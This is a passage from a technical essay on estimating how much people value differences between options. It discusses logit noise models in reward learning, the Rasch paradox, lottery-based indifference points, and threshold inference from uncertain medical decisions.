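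Freedman and colleagues tested the method on two simulated teachers, with β of 0.01 and 1. After 1,000 random steps, they rescaled the estimates so that the larger one equalled 1 and compared them with the true values. The mean squared error over 100 simulations was 0.061, which they describe as accurate. Its square root is about 0.25, and because the rescaling fixes the larger estimate at 1, most of the error must fall on the estimate for the teacher with β of 0.01. The method could evidently identify one teacher as much noisier than the other, but it could not measure the ratio between their β values.

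The vaccine trial shows how easily β can be put in the wrong units. To get a β for each test, Freedman and colleagues treated its sensitivity, the share of infections it detects, as the probability that it "prefers" an uninfected patient to an infected one. A β of 2.54 corresponds to a sensitivity of 93%, a plausible figure for a PCR test, only if the two patients differ in value by 1. But the values in the trial run from 0.5 for a patient with a fever to 8 for one with no symptoms. Across that gap of 7.5, the same test would err once in about 190 million comparisons.

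### What artificial choosers leave untested

In both studies of comparisons, the researchers generated the teachers' errors from the logit formula, and the learner then inverted the same formula. The simulations can therefore show that an algorithm extracts the information that errors contain under the formula, but not that real errors contain it. If people err because they are tired or misread the question, a learner that assumes the formula will still convert their error rates into gaps in value, and those gaps will be wrong.

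Chan and colleagues tested a learner with the wrong model of the person. They gave simulated people various biases, while the learner assumed logit noise with a β of 10. In the random decision problems, this mistake hurt the learner's inferences far more than any of the biases did when the learner modelled them correctly. Sometimes the learner would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial beliefs.

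In the grid world, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. A learner that assumes logit noise mistakes this limit on planning for a weak preference, and infers that the distant reward cannot be worth much more than the near one.

In many cases, a learner with the right type of bias in its model of the person did much better than one that assumed logit noise, even when the model had the wrong strength for that bias. Modelling one form of short-sightedness as another also beat assuming logit noise. But Chan and colleagues say that learning more from an irrational person than from a rational one still requires a precise model of the person's irrationality.

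Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that a real teacher's β would probably vary by subject. Someone might judge cleanliness reliably but spiciness badly. A learner that used a single β for both would interpret the extra errors about spiciness as a sign that spiciness mattered less.

Both studies also give all the teachers the same values. Freedman and colleagues note that annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time in earlier projects that trained language models on human feedback. Some of those disagreements may be errors and others differences in taste, and the formula does not distinguish the two, as with the commuters split between bus and car. Freedman and colleagues also warn that estimates of β could be biased against people of a particular education or cultural background, so the learner might rarely ask them anything.

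Chan and colleagues suggest that people could reveal more about what they want by deliberately acting short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot. The demonstrators' short-sightedness would have to match the robot's model of it, and the researchers leave it to studies with real users to test whether anyone can do this.

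## The objection that choice errors do not measure how much an option matters

The simulated teachers in those studies erred mainly when two options were close in value. Real people also make mistakes because a difference is hard to spot, even when much depends on it. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* uses two pairs of written answers to show that choice frequency may not reflect importance. In one pair, the answers are identical except that one contains an obvious spelling error. In the other, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. People would choose the better answer nearly 100% of the time in both pairs, so a Bradley–Terry model would assign the two improvements equal importance.

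A defender of the formula can reply that "nearly 100%" covers a wide range of gaps, and that we only need more data to tell them apart. If people choose the misspelled answer once in a hundred times and the dangerous advice once in a million, the formula gives gaps of 4.6 and 13.8, so the medical correction matters three times as much. That still seems far too little. The inferred gap grows only with the logarithm of the odds, so for the medical correction to matter a thousand times as much, people would have to choose the dangerous answer so rarely that the number of choices per error had almost 2,000 digits. Once the lesser improvement wins 99% of the time, we could not infer from any realistic number of choices that another improvement matters vastly more.

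The objection is stronger when the dangerous mistake is hard to see. Suppose one answer recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug, and readers without medical training choose the correct answer only 60% of the time. If they choose the correctly spelled answer 99.9% of the time, the formula gives a gap of 0.4 for the dose and 6.9 for the spelling, which makes the spelling 17 times as important. Collecting more choices would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

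The formula may be right that these readers hardly prefer either answer, since they don't know which dose is safe. But an AI system trained on their choices should aim for what they would want if they knew. One could also keep the formula by giving the readers a high β for spelling and a low one for doses, but the analyst would then need a separate β for each kind of question.

### Equally often noticed differences

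Psychologists had this argument in the 1890s, when they used errors to measure sensations. Cattell and Fullerton's *The Psychophysics of Movement* summarises a study of more than 20,000 judgments. The Fullerton–Cattell rule, which later psychologists named after them, turns such judgments into a scale by treating differences as equal if people notice them equally often, unless people always or never notice them. If judges tell A from B as often as they tell C from D, the two differences count as the same size. If they tell both pairs apart every time, the rule cannot be used to compare the differences. That exception covers Tom's hundred error-free choices, and it nearly covers the original spelling and medical pairs.

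One way around the exception goes back to Fechner. An experimenter can measure a difference that people always notice by counting the barely noticeable steps that fit inside it. Dzhafarov and Colonius explain that this count is approximately proportional to Fechner's measure of dissimilarity if Weber's law holds, meaning that the smallest noticeable change is a constant fraction of the stimulus. The method suits weights because one can always make another weight between two others. For the medical pair, somebody would have to write a series of answers, each slightly more dangerous than the last. The count would then depend on how easily readers could see each step, so the original objection would still apply.

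In *On Errors of Observation*, an 1892 talk to the American Psychological Association, James McKeen Cattell rejected the use of errors to measure how strong a sensation is. He pointed out that training, attention and the state of the nervous system all affect how often people err, and that error rates can change a lot while the sensation seems about as strong as before. He expected a post-office clerk to make fewer errors than a blacksmith when judging very light weights, and more when judging heavy ones. If errors measured felt heaviness, the difference in weight between two letters would have to feel larger to the clerk than to the blacksmith, and there is no reason to think it does.

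Cattell thought that errors were informative. In one series of 3,000 trials with lifted weights, his and Fullerton's observers were unsure 23% of the time, yet their guesses in those cases were right 62.5% of the time. Their errors therefore revealed differences too small for them to notice. But he doubted whether those were differences in the strength of the sensation. He was also sceptical of asking people directly, because he suspected that someone who sets a light midway between two others relies on what they know about physical brightness.

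In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone accepts the rule when all the specimens are equally ambiguous and shows how it fails otherwise. Suppose handwriting specimens B and C are both better than A by the same amount on average, but judges disagree much more about C. They might prefer B to A 90% or 95% of the time but C to A only 70% or 80% of the time. Thurstone thought equal ambiguity was probably a safe assumption for lifted weights, because they look alike and careful experimenters keep them at the same temperature. He thought it was unlikely for English compositions, and a chatbot's answers are much more like compositions than weights.

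An analyst can sometimes detect the problem from the choices alone. If judges prefer B to A 92% of the time and C to A 75% of the time, a logit model with a single β predicts that they prefer B to C 79% of the time. In Thurstone's example they split evenly between B and C, so an analyst who made that third comparison would know that something was wrong. The check is weaker in the earlier example, where each specimen fluctuated one and a half times as much as the one below it. An analyst who assumed equal ambiguity would predict that judges prefer the highest specimen to the lowest 87% of the time. The true figure is 84.5%, and detecting the difference would take about 3,000 judgments. The spelling and medical pairs have no answer in common, so a third comparison would require asking people to compare answers to different questions.

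### Michell's Rasch paradox

Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, raised a more general objection to tests of ability. Many such tests use the Rasch model, in which a person of ability θ answers a question of difficulty δ correctly with probability 1/(1+exp(−(θ−δ))). This is the logit formula with θ−δ in place of βΔ.

If the examiners could remove everything that makes people slip, such as tiredness and distraction, everyone would correctly answer every question within their ability and none beyond it. Those answers would rank the people and the questions but would not show how far apart they are. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, finds this paradoxical, because better observation normally improves a measurement, but here it would reduce the measurement to a ranking. The argument has become known as the Rasch paradox.

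Michell's objection rests on the same mathematics as the case for noisy teachers. Barnett and colleagues treat the gap in value between options as real and conclude that a learner should sometimes consult a less consistent person, but Michell doubts that anyone has shown there is a gap to measure. He compares the psychometrician to an astronomer who sees planets around a star through a haze. If the haze cleared and the planets disappeared, the astronomer would conclude that the haze had produced them.

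The analogy proves less than it seems to, because a real quantity can also become undetectable when noise is removed. In the dithering example, removing the added noise hides the signal again, though it still exists. But the engineer knows what noise was added and can check the signal in other ways. Michell (2004) complains in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* that psychometricians have neither advantage, and so derive "what they want most (measures) from what they know least". He accepts that the shape of the errors reflects real quantities if the model is true, but he demands separate evidence that it is.

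Psychometricians have given several replies. Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) argue that the models contain probabilities because tests contain measurement error, which an analyst has to deal with somehow. This justifies including some noise in the model, but not giving it a particular shape. *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008) concedes that fitting a Rasch model does not automatically produce a measurement of this kind, but maintains that it could in principle. In a short exchange with Andrew Ward about Michell's 2004 article, Mike Linacre answers that the model needs only an attribute that people can have more or less of. If so, the model can be useful even if its numbers are not evidence that the attribute itself comes in measurable amounts, which was Michell's question.

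Others deny that there is a paradox. Sijtsma and Emons (2013), in *Separating models, ideas, and data to avoid a paradox*, argue that the debate confuses a formal model, a theory of how people answer questions, and the data they produce. They were replying to Stephen Humphry, who held that the paradox can occur if the measurement procedure is precise enough. Michell (2014), in *The Rasch paradox, conjoint measurement, and psychometrics*, argues that the paradox is genuine. Both sides can agree that the distances depend mathematically on the errors and that a good fit to the data is the usual evidence that the errors have the right form.

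That evidence may be weak. *Measurement and Mind* describes a simulation that starts with 1,000 people's error-free answers to ten questions and mixes in a growing share of random answers. A standard test rejected the Rasch model when up to about 35% of the data was random. From about 65% upwards, the model appeared to fit perfectly, even though the random answers carried no information about anyone's ability. A good fit therefore does not show that an attribute has measurable sizes. The simulation doesn't show that it lacks them either, because the simulated abilities were numbers from a normal distribution and so did have sizes, although the error-free answers depended only on their order.

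Michell proposes a better test, which compares how often an abler person gets a harder question right with how often a less able person gets an easier one right. Knowing only who is abler and which question is harder is not enough to predict which should happen more often, but if ability and difficulty are both quantities, the results of many such comparisons have to fit together in particular ways. The quadruple condition is a similar test for choices between options. Michell considers even his own test second best, because it still relies on the pattern of errors to detect quantities. He would prefer a psychological theory that explained what made one question twice as hard as another.

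Brzezińska, Sagan and Rybicka (2018), in *IRT Measurement Models for Conjoint Analysis*, extend the paradox to consumer preferences. They asked Polish bank customers to choose one account from each of 28 pairs, and fitted a separate Rasch model for each of eight accounts. They describe the paradox but still treat the models' scores as measurements, although a chi-squared test rejects all eight models at the 5% level.

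Michell's demand for separate evidence is easier to meet for preferences than for ability. People regularly give up one good thing for another, and an analyst can observe the rate at which they do so without assuming anything about errors. If someone would pay ten times as much to avoid the wrong dose as to avoid the misspelling, the analyst can compare that ratio with the one estimated from their choice frequencies.

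### The same choices from different gaps

How often someone chooses the better option depends only on the product of β, their consistency, and Δ, the gap in value between the options. Someone with a β of 1 and a gap of 4 therefore chooses the better option as often as someone with a β of 4 and a gap of 1 (98.2% of the time). Their choices between other pairs of options do not distinguish them if all the first person's gaps are four times as large as the second's.

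Economists and marketing researchers who study choices between products or journeys call β the scale factor. In 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere showed how differences in it can distort comparisons between groups of people. Suppose a logit model of commuting gives one group a coefficient of −0.04 per minute of travel and −0.20 per dollar of cost, and gives another group −0.08 and −0.40. Each group would pay 20 cents to save a minute, so the second group's coefficients could be twice as large only because it chooses more consistently, not because it cares twice as much about time and money. Swait and Louviere propose testing first whether the two sets of coefficients are the same apart from a common multiplier, and only then whether the multiplier is 1.

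This works because dividing the two coefficients for the same group cancels β, but β doesn't cancel if it varies with the kind of question. A reader who chooses the correct dose 60% of the time might have a gap of 1 and a β of 0.4 for doses, or a gap of 100 and a β of 0.004. Comparing several people on a shared pair, as Freedman and colleagues do, shows who is more consistent on that pair, but not whether one person is more consistent about spelling than about medicine. People may also read more carefully when they know that a lot depends on their answer. Important choices would then produce fewer errors partly because β was higher, but anyone using the formula would attribute the whole change to Δ.

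Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, avoid the confound by assigning each outcome a number of points. They tell a person these values, ask for feedback that follows them, and find the β that makes the person's responses most probable. They do this separately for three kinds of feedback: demonstrations of a task, comparisons between two routes, and decisions about when to stop a robot.

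In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, a person gave feedback five times for each of four sets of points the learner knew, then five times for a set it didn't know. When the person was very noisy, a learner that fitted β did much better than one that assumed a β of 1, and about as well as one that knew the true β. Fitting β also helped when the person had systematic biases that the logit model leaves out. Ghosal and colleagues also report benefits in a study with real people.

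They also found that guessing β too high does much more harm than guessing it too low. Suppose A is worth 1 more than B and the person chooses B once. Under the true values, that choice has a probability of 27% if the learner assumes a β of 1, but only 0.005% if it assumes a β of 10. With the higher β, one slip is almost enough for the learner to rule out the true values. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise guessing low when there is no good estimate of β.

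That is good advice for a learner that only needs to find the best route, and they score the learner by how much it loses when it follows the rewards it inferred. It is riskier for measuring importance, because assuming too low a β for spelling inflates every gap in spelling, as in the example of the medical specialist. Ghosal and colleagues argue that the true rewards best fit an error-free person's choices whatever β the learner assumes. This is true of the order of the rewards but not of the size of the gaps, because doubling all the gaps would make an error-free record even more probable.

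Consistent people are also hard to calibrate, because a record without errors again gives an infinite estimate of β. The researcher can fix this by using pairs with closer point values, since the points are known. But following somebody else's points is a different task from consulting one's own values, and people may be more consistent at one than the other. This problem is harder to fix, because calibrating a reader's β for medical advice directly would require pairs of medical answers with known gaps in value to that reader, and the comparisons were supposed to reveal those gaps.

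### How the assumed noise affects gaps near certainty

Even an analyst who knows β must assume a shape for the noise to convert a percentage into a gap. Moving from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the gap by 1.50 under the logit model and by 1.33 under the probit model, which uses normally distributed noise, as Thurstone did. The table adds two more extreme shapes, uniform noise, which has a strict upper limit, and Cauchy noise, which produces very large disturbances fairly often.

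| Noise in the comparison | Increase in gap from 60% to 70% | Increase in gap from 99% to 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.00 times | 1.02 times |
| Normal (probit) | 2.07 times | 1.33 times |
| Logistic (logit) | 2.09 times | 1.50 times |
| Cauchy | 2.24 times | 10 times |

The choice between these four makes little difference for someone who errs often, but it can determine the answer for someone who rarely errs, so Michell's complaint about the shape of error is strongest there.

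The shape of the noise is testable in principle. If someone chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, the logit model predicts that they will choose A over C 98.8% of the time, and the probit model predicts 99.5%. Distinguishing these predictions would take roughly 1,800 choices between A and C, provided that every error came from the comparison itself.

Careless slips make the test unreliable. Suppose a person presses the button they didn't intend 1% of the time, whatever the options are. Someone who would otherwise choose correctly 99% of the time drops to 98.0%, and someone at 99.9% drops to 98.9%. An analyst who ignored the slips would calculate logit gaps of 3.9 and 4.5 instead of 4.6 and 6.9. However large the true gap was, the estimate would not exceed 4.6 on average, because the slips alone would produce a 1% error rate. Near that limit, slips hide both the difference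 between logit and probit and the difference between a large gap and a much larger one.

An analyst can add a slip rate to the model, but the rate has to be extremely accurate. If the true slip rate is 1%, the person at 99.9% errs in 1.098% of choices. An analyst who assumes a slip rate of 0.9% infers a gap of 6.2. With an assumed rate of 1.1%, slips alone would produce more errors than the person made, so the best estimate of the gap is infinite. Analysts can reduce this problem by instead using pairs on which the person errs more often, where a slip rate of 1% matters much less.

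### Training people to follow the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues try to change how people choose, rather than changing the model to suit the person as the earlier replies do. Their participants learned the scoring rules of a game in which a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. They then compared short stretches of driving. One preference model assumes that people favour the stretch that earns more points. Another assumes that they favour the stretch with less regret, which is how far its decisions fall short of the best available ones.

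Telling participants the points or the regret for each stretch made their preferences fit the corresponding model significantly better. So did training them to calculate these numbers, with ten people in each group. Rewording the question had weaker effects. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people significantly towards the points model, while asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect. When people who had been trained on one game judged another, the training still worked for points but not for regret, perhaps because regret was tiring to calculate.

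A better fit did not always lead to better learning. People trained to count points had preferences that fitted the points model better than untrained people's did, but the rewards an algorithm learned from the trained people's preferences produced good driving less often. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a problem with identifying rewards under the points model.

These experiments show that researchers can influence which quantity people compare. This could help with the spelling and medical examples if, for instance, readers learned to judge answers by the harm they might do. But the training did not aim to make errors follow the logit curve, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues set aside questions about the form of human irrationality. They also did not measure β separately. Multiplying all the points by a constant changes the model's predictions exactly as a change in β would,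 so they tried a range of multipliers and kept the one that fitted best.

The training also made people choose the stretch with the better score more often, whether the score was points or regret. This makes their rankings more reliable, but it also removes some of the errors that researchers need if they want to infer the size of each gap from how often people err.

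## The case for changing the questions: lotteries, prices and uncertain decisions

A researcher loses information when a chooser makes no errors only if the options stay fixed. The observer learned little from Tom's hundred choices because they were all between the same A and B. The observer can learn more by changing the question. If one option is varied until Tom switches, his consistency helps, because no mistakes obscure the point at which he switches.

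### Finding the indifference point with lotteries

To measure the gap between A and B this way, the observer needs a third option, C, which Tom likes less than either. The observer offers him a choice between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Tom takes the lottery when p is close to 1 and takes B when p is close to 0, so he is indifferent at some value of p in between.

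Expected utility theory assumes that people value a lottery at the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If we set the value of C to 0 and the value of A to 1, the lottery is worth p, and the indifference point p* is the value of B on that scale:

p* = (value of B − value of C) / (value of A − value of C)

Suppose Tom's indifference point is 70%. The observer doesn't know this, and starts in the middle of the range.

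| Question | Chance of A in the lottery | Tom's choice | Range left for p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | B | 50% to 100% |
| 2 | 75% | Lottery | 50% to 75% |
| 3 | 62.5% | B | 62.5% to 75% |
| 4 | 68.8% | B | 68.8% to 75% |
| 5 | 71.9% | Lottery | 68.8% to 71.9% |
| 6 | 70.3% | Lottery | 68.8% to 70.3% |
| 7 | 69.5% | B | 69.5% to 70.3% |

Each answer halves the range, so seven answers locate the indifference point within 1/128. The observer then knows that the gap between B and C is about 2.3 times the gap between A and B. Error-free choices among the three options alone could never reveal that ratio.

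The method also works for the spelling and medical answers, where choice frequencies did badly. The researcher could offer a person a choice between an answer that certainly contains the spelling error and a correctly spelled answer that has some chance of containing the dangerous advice. If the person switches when that chance is 1 in 1,000, they consider the dangerous advice 1,000 times as bad as the misspelling. If the researcher tries 1 in 1,024 first and then repeatedly halves the range of possible exponents of two, five choices are enough to find any ratio up to a million to within a factor of two. The person must know which advice is dangerous and respond sensibly to a chance of 1 in 1,000.

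Skalse and colleagues show, for reward learning in general, that if a person compares lotteries over whole courses of behaviour and never errs, their choices determine the value of each one, except for the zero and unit of the scale. This follows from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Choices that involve risk can therefore provide cardinal information, as noisy choices can.

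*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proves that if people compare stretches of behaviour by total reward and never err, even unlimited comparisons may not reveal how best to behave. For example, suppose a safe action leads to B and a risky one leads to A or C with equal probability. Someone who knows only that A is better than B and B is better than C can't tell which action to take, because that depends on how much better A is than B and B is than C.

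If people instead judge the decisions by their regret, comparing the safe action with the risky one amounts to answering a lottery question at p = 50%. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind identify a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one. The sizes of the gaps can still be uncertain, since a single gamble shows only whether the indifference point is above or below 50%.

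### Why consistency helps when the options can vary

Suppose Tom's choices follow the logit model with a β of 20, on a scale where the gap between A and C is 1. He would almost never choose C over A. But he chooses the lottery over B with probability 1/(1+exp(−β(p − p*))), where p* is 70%, so his choices vary most when p is near that value. At p = 75%, he chooses B 27% of the time, even though he values the lottery more.

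For a given β, a comparison measures the gap between two options most precisely when they are tied. An observer with a fixed pair has to accept whatever gap there is, but one who can change the questions can keep asking near the tie. The standard error of the estimated indifference point is then about 2/(β√n) after n questions, so it falls as β rises. Reducing it to one percentage point takes 100 questions when β is 20 and 40,000 when β is 1. Greater consistency therefore makes measurement easier, whereas with a fixed pair a person could be too consistent to measure.

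The indifference point also avoids much of the trouble with interpreting errors. It is the point where choices split evenly, whatever β is. Logistic, normal and Cauchy noise all give the same point because all three are symmetric, and pressing the wrong button 1% of the time doesn't move it either. Lopsided errors can bias the estimate, however. If Tom tends to pick the certain option when he is confused, his choices will split evenly at a p above his true indifference point.

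### What one wrong answer does to the search

The halving search discards half the remaining range after each answer, so one mistake can permanently exclude the true value. Suppose Tom picks the lottery by mistake on the first question. The observer concludes that p* is below 50%. Tom answers the next six questions correctly, but those answers can only raise the estimate toward 50%. The search ends between 49.2% and 50%, which makes the two gaps look about equal when one is actually 2.3 times the other.

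After a mistake, the search generally ends next to the probability where the mistake happened. Under the logit model this usually makes the error in the estimate small, because mistakes are common only near the indifference point. With a β of 20, Tom would get the first question wrong only 2% of the time. A careless slip, however, is as likely on the first question as on the last, so it can throw the estimate off by much more. After a slip on the first question, Tom gives the same answer six times in a row, so the observer might notice and could ask that question again.

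Real people often make mistakes with lotteries. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) cites evidence that people are consistent in about 75–85% of risky choices. Suppose this means that people who face the same choice twice give the same answer 80% of the time, and that all questions are equally hard. Each answer is then right 89% of the time, and all seven are right only 43% of the time.

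The obvious protection is to ask every question several times and take the majority answer. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) uses this method as a benchmark. Asking each question seven times would raise the chance of a correct search from 43% to 97%, but it would take 49 questions instead of seven. Repetition also works poorly near the indifference point, where the person's answers are nearly random.

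*Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) deals with errors that become more common near the target. Its algorithm first treats every position as equally likely and queries the middle one. After each answer, it raises the probability of the positions that fit and lowers the others without ruling any out, so later answers can correct an early mistake. It only has to find a position where the choices are close enough to an even split. In experiments with a billion positions, repetition took 2.3 times as many questions as this algorithm.

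Chen and Liu instead fit all of a person's lottery choices at once, estimating the value of each outcome and the amount of noise. Here too the choices determine only the product βΔ, so the method recovers only the relative sizes of the gaps. It excludes people who never err and sets a minimum amount of noise, so it is not designed for Tom, for whom the simple search is enough.

### Tradeoffs between several attributes

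An observer can also find tradeoffs without lotteries if the options have several attributes. Suppose someone looking for a flat values a garden as much as a commute that is 23 minutes shorter. They will choose a flat with a garden and a 40-minute commute over one with no garden and a 20-minute commute, but not over one with no garden and a 10-minute commute. If the observer knows that a garden is worth between 0 and 64 minutes, six error-free answers are enough to locate the tradeoff to within a minute.

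With more attributes, the observer looks for one weight per attribute, and each answer rules out the weights on one side of a plane. Marketing researchers have used this polyhedral method since the early 2000s. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026) point out in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* that nobody had proved the method always finds the true weights. Two questions in a row may cut the set of remaining possible weights in nearly the same direction, leaving it long and thin.

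Their own version finds the smallest ball that contains all the remaining weights, then asks a round of questions that cut through its centre at right angles to one another. With N attributes, a round has N − 1 questions and multiplies the radius of the ball by at most √(1 − 1/(N − 1)). If the weights are positive and add up to 1, their formula guarantees an error below 0.01 after 30 questions for three attributes, 144 for five and 801 for ten. These are upper limits on the number of questions needed, and they rise quickly as attributes are added.

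Error-free choices reveal only the ratios of the weights, so making the weights add up to 1 is a convention. The ratios are enough to choose between any two flats, but deciding whether the choice of flat matters more to this person than the choice of job requires some questions that involve both.

Wei and colleagues assume that people answer without error and that each attribute adds a fixed amount of value per unit. The second assumption fails if, for example, a garden is worth less to someone who gets home after dark, because there is then no single tradeoff to find. Errors cause the same trouble as in the halving search. *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* warns that they propagate through later questions, and *Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* notes that the polyhedral method performs worse when errors are frequent.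 Both papers propose Bayesian versions that tolerate some mistakes. Another remedy, which Wei and colleagues credit to Bertsimas and O'Hair, allows for a limited number of wrong answers.

### Chains of close options

Sometimes an observer can't mix two options in a lottery or trade them off against something else, but can find other options whose values lie between theirs. If the specialist with a β of 5 compares two medical answers whose values differ by 2, the observer would need roughly 22,000 direct comparisons to measure that gap to within 10%.

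Suppose the observer adds three answers of intermediate quality, making a chain of four steps of 0.5 each. The specialist errs about 8% of the time on each step. The observer measures each step separately and adds the results. About 57 comparisons per step, or 228 in all, give the same precision as 22,000 comparisons of the two end answers. The best chain has steps with a βΔ of about 2.4, the easiest size to measure.

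A chain is also less sensitive to slips. Suppose the true βΔ is 10 and the specialist presses the wrong button 1% of the time. A direct comparison will rarely give an estimate above 4.6, while the chain gives about 9.5, because errors are already fairly common in the chain's comparisons and a few more make little difference.

Chen, Gao and Zhang (2021), in *Optimal Full Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, use a similar idea to rank players. Their algorithm divides the players into groups of similar skill, then estimates skill within each group. But they only want to order the players, and a chain that measures gaps in value needs more assumptions. Such a chain still infers value from errors, so it is open to the objection that errors may reflect how hard a difference is to spot. The specialist's β must also stay the same along the chain, or the observer will add up steps measured in different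 units.

The options in the chain should differ in only one respect. Savage's pony would make a poor link between the two bicycles, because adding the boy's two slight preferences would suggest that he hardly prefers the better bicycle to the ordinary one. A series of bicycles, each with slightly better brakes, would probably give a more sensible total.

### Learning from decisions under uncertainty

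Researchers don't always need to invent lottery questions, because people often have to act without knowing which action is right. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) study what an observer can infer from such decisions. Their main example is an emergency-room doctor who has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The doctor sees the patient's records and test results, but doesn't know whether the patient is having a heart attack.

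The doctor can err by treating someone who isn't having a heart attack or by failing to treat someone who is. Laidlaw and Russell prove that, however the doctor values the four possible outcomes, a single number c between 0 and 1 is enough to describe the tradeoff. Unnecessary treatment has a loss of c, and a missed heart attack has a loss of 1 − c.

Let q be the probability that the patient is having a heart attack, given what the doctor has seen. Let c be the loss from an unnecessary treatment and 1 − c the loss from a missed heart attack. The expected loss is c(1 − q) from treating and (1 − c)q from not treating. Treating has the smaller expected loss when q is greater than c, so a doctor who minimises expected loss treats every patient whose q is at least c. If the doctor starts treating at a probability of 10%, then c = 0.1, and the doctor considers a missed heart attack nine times as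 bad as an unnecessary treatment.

An observer who can calculate q for each patient only has to find the threshold. Every treated patient puts an upper limit on c, and every untreated patient puts a lower limit on it. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the estimate of c will be within ε of the truth, with probability at least 1 − δ, after m decisions, where

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

Here ε is the largest acceptable error, δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it, and p_c is the density of patients near the threshold c. The bands of width ε just above and just below c must each contain at least a share p_c ε of all patients. The formula comes from bounding the probability that at least one of these bands contains no sampled patient. That probability is at most exp(−m p_c ε) for a single band, so it is at most 2 exp(−m p_c ε) for the two together.

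If patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p_c is 1. An observer then needs about 184 decisions to estimate c to within 0.02 with 95% confidence. If most patients are clear cases and p_c is 0.1, the observer needs about 1,840. For a fixed δ, the number of decisions needed is of order 1/(p_c ε), and Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can reduce it by more than a constant factor.

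Halving ε thus doubles the number of decisions. It would quadruple the number if the observer had to estimate c from the frequency of random errors. The observer needs fewer decisions here because the doctor is perfectly consistent, so a single patient on each side of the threshold is enough to estimate c.

When the right answer is always obvious, the observer can learn almost nothing. A doctor who knew for certain which patients were having heart attacks would treat exactly those patients whether c was 0.01 or 0.99. Laidlaw and Russell prove that in this case, for any ε below a quarter, any method and any number of decisions, there is some value of c for which the estimate is off by at least ε at least half the time. They also give the example of a traveller who may carry a dangerous disease. Nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly reliable negative test, but if the traveller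 has some symptoms and no test result, the decision depends on how one weighs public health against individual freedom.

None of this depends on choice errors. If the doctor treats a patient who has a 15% chance of a heart attack and the patient turns out to be well, the treatment was unnecessary, but it was still the option the doctor valued more given the information available.

### When the decision-maker ignores some of the evidence

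Doctors don't always use all the evidence well. Laidlaw and Russell object to modelling this as logit noise, because a doctor is unlikely to randomly leave an obvious heart attack untreated. Instead, they assume that the doctor picks the best rule from a limited set, such as rules that use only blood pressure and heart rate.

If the observer knows which evidence the doctor uses, they can calculate the probability of a heart attack from that evidence alone and look for the threshold in those probabilities. The formula for m still holds, but p_c now describes the density of these probabilities near the threshold. The proof requires that raising c only moves patients from treated to untreated, which is true of rules that use a fixed part of the evidence.

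If the observer doesn't know what the doctor is ignoring, they also have to work that out. The number of decisions needed then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, and also with the variety of rules the doctor might be using. Laidlaw and Russell also have to assume a limit on how quickly the doctor's rule can diverge from rules based on other evidence as c changes, because without it c is sometimes impossible to identify. They show that even unlimited data may leave c uncertain if the observer assumes only that the doctor's decisions are nearly as good as the best possible ones.

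Estimating c separately for different groups of patients tests for fairness. A doctor who has one threshold for insured patients and another for uninsured ones is weighing the two mistakes differently for each group.

The biggest practical difficulty is that the observer has to know q and assume that the doctor knows it too. Suppose a doctor has a c of 0.2 but believes that patients with a 10% chance of a heart attack have a 20% chance. This doctor starts treating at a true probability of 10%, so the observer infers a c of 0.1 and concludes that the doctor considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, when the correct figure is four. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that the true probabilities are rarely known in practice, and leave estimating them to other statistical methods.

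### Random prices and known noise

A researcher can also supply the variation by attaching a random price to one option. Suppose having A instead of B is worth £30 to Tom. The researcher draws a price between £0 and £100, with every price equally likely, and asks whether he would pay it for A. Tom says yes whenever the price is below £30, so over many questions he says yes 30% of the time. The arithmetic is the same as in dithering. The share of yes answers reveals how much more he values A than B, even though he makes no errors.

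The researcher knows each price, so they can estimate Tom's value more precisely than by counting his yes answers. After 100 random prices, the highest price that Tom accepts and the lowest that he refuses will be about £2 apart on average. A halving search would narrow the range to less than £1 in seven questions. Random prices therefore take more questions to measure one reliable person, but they are safer when people make mistakes. If Tom wrongly says yes to £50 at the start of a halving search, the search ends £20 too high. One wrong answer among 100 random prices changes the share of yes answers by one percentage point, which moves an estimate based on that share by £1.

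Random prices are also useful when each person can answer only once. If 1,000 people each face one random price, and each values the difference at between £0 and £100, the share who say yes gives the average value with a standard error of at most £1.60. It does not show how much any one person values the difference.

Engineers have worked out the mathematics of this for one-bit measurements, which record only whether a quantity is positive or negative. In *One-bit compressive sensing with norm estimation*, Knudson, Saab and Ward (2014) consider a device that repeatedly multiplies an unknown list of numbers, x, by a known random list, adds up the results and records the sign of the total. Doubling every number in x leaves all the signs unchanged, so the device reveals the ratios between the numbers but not their overall size. If x is a person's weights and each random list is the difference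 in attributes between two options, that overall size is the scale missing from error-free choices between flats.

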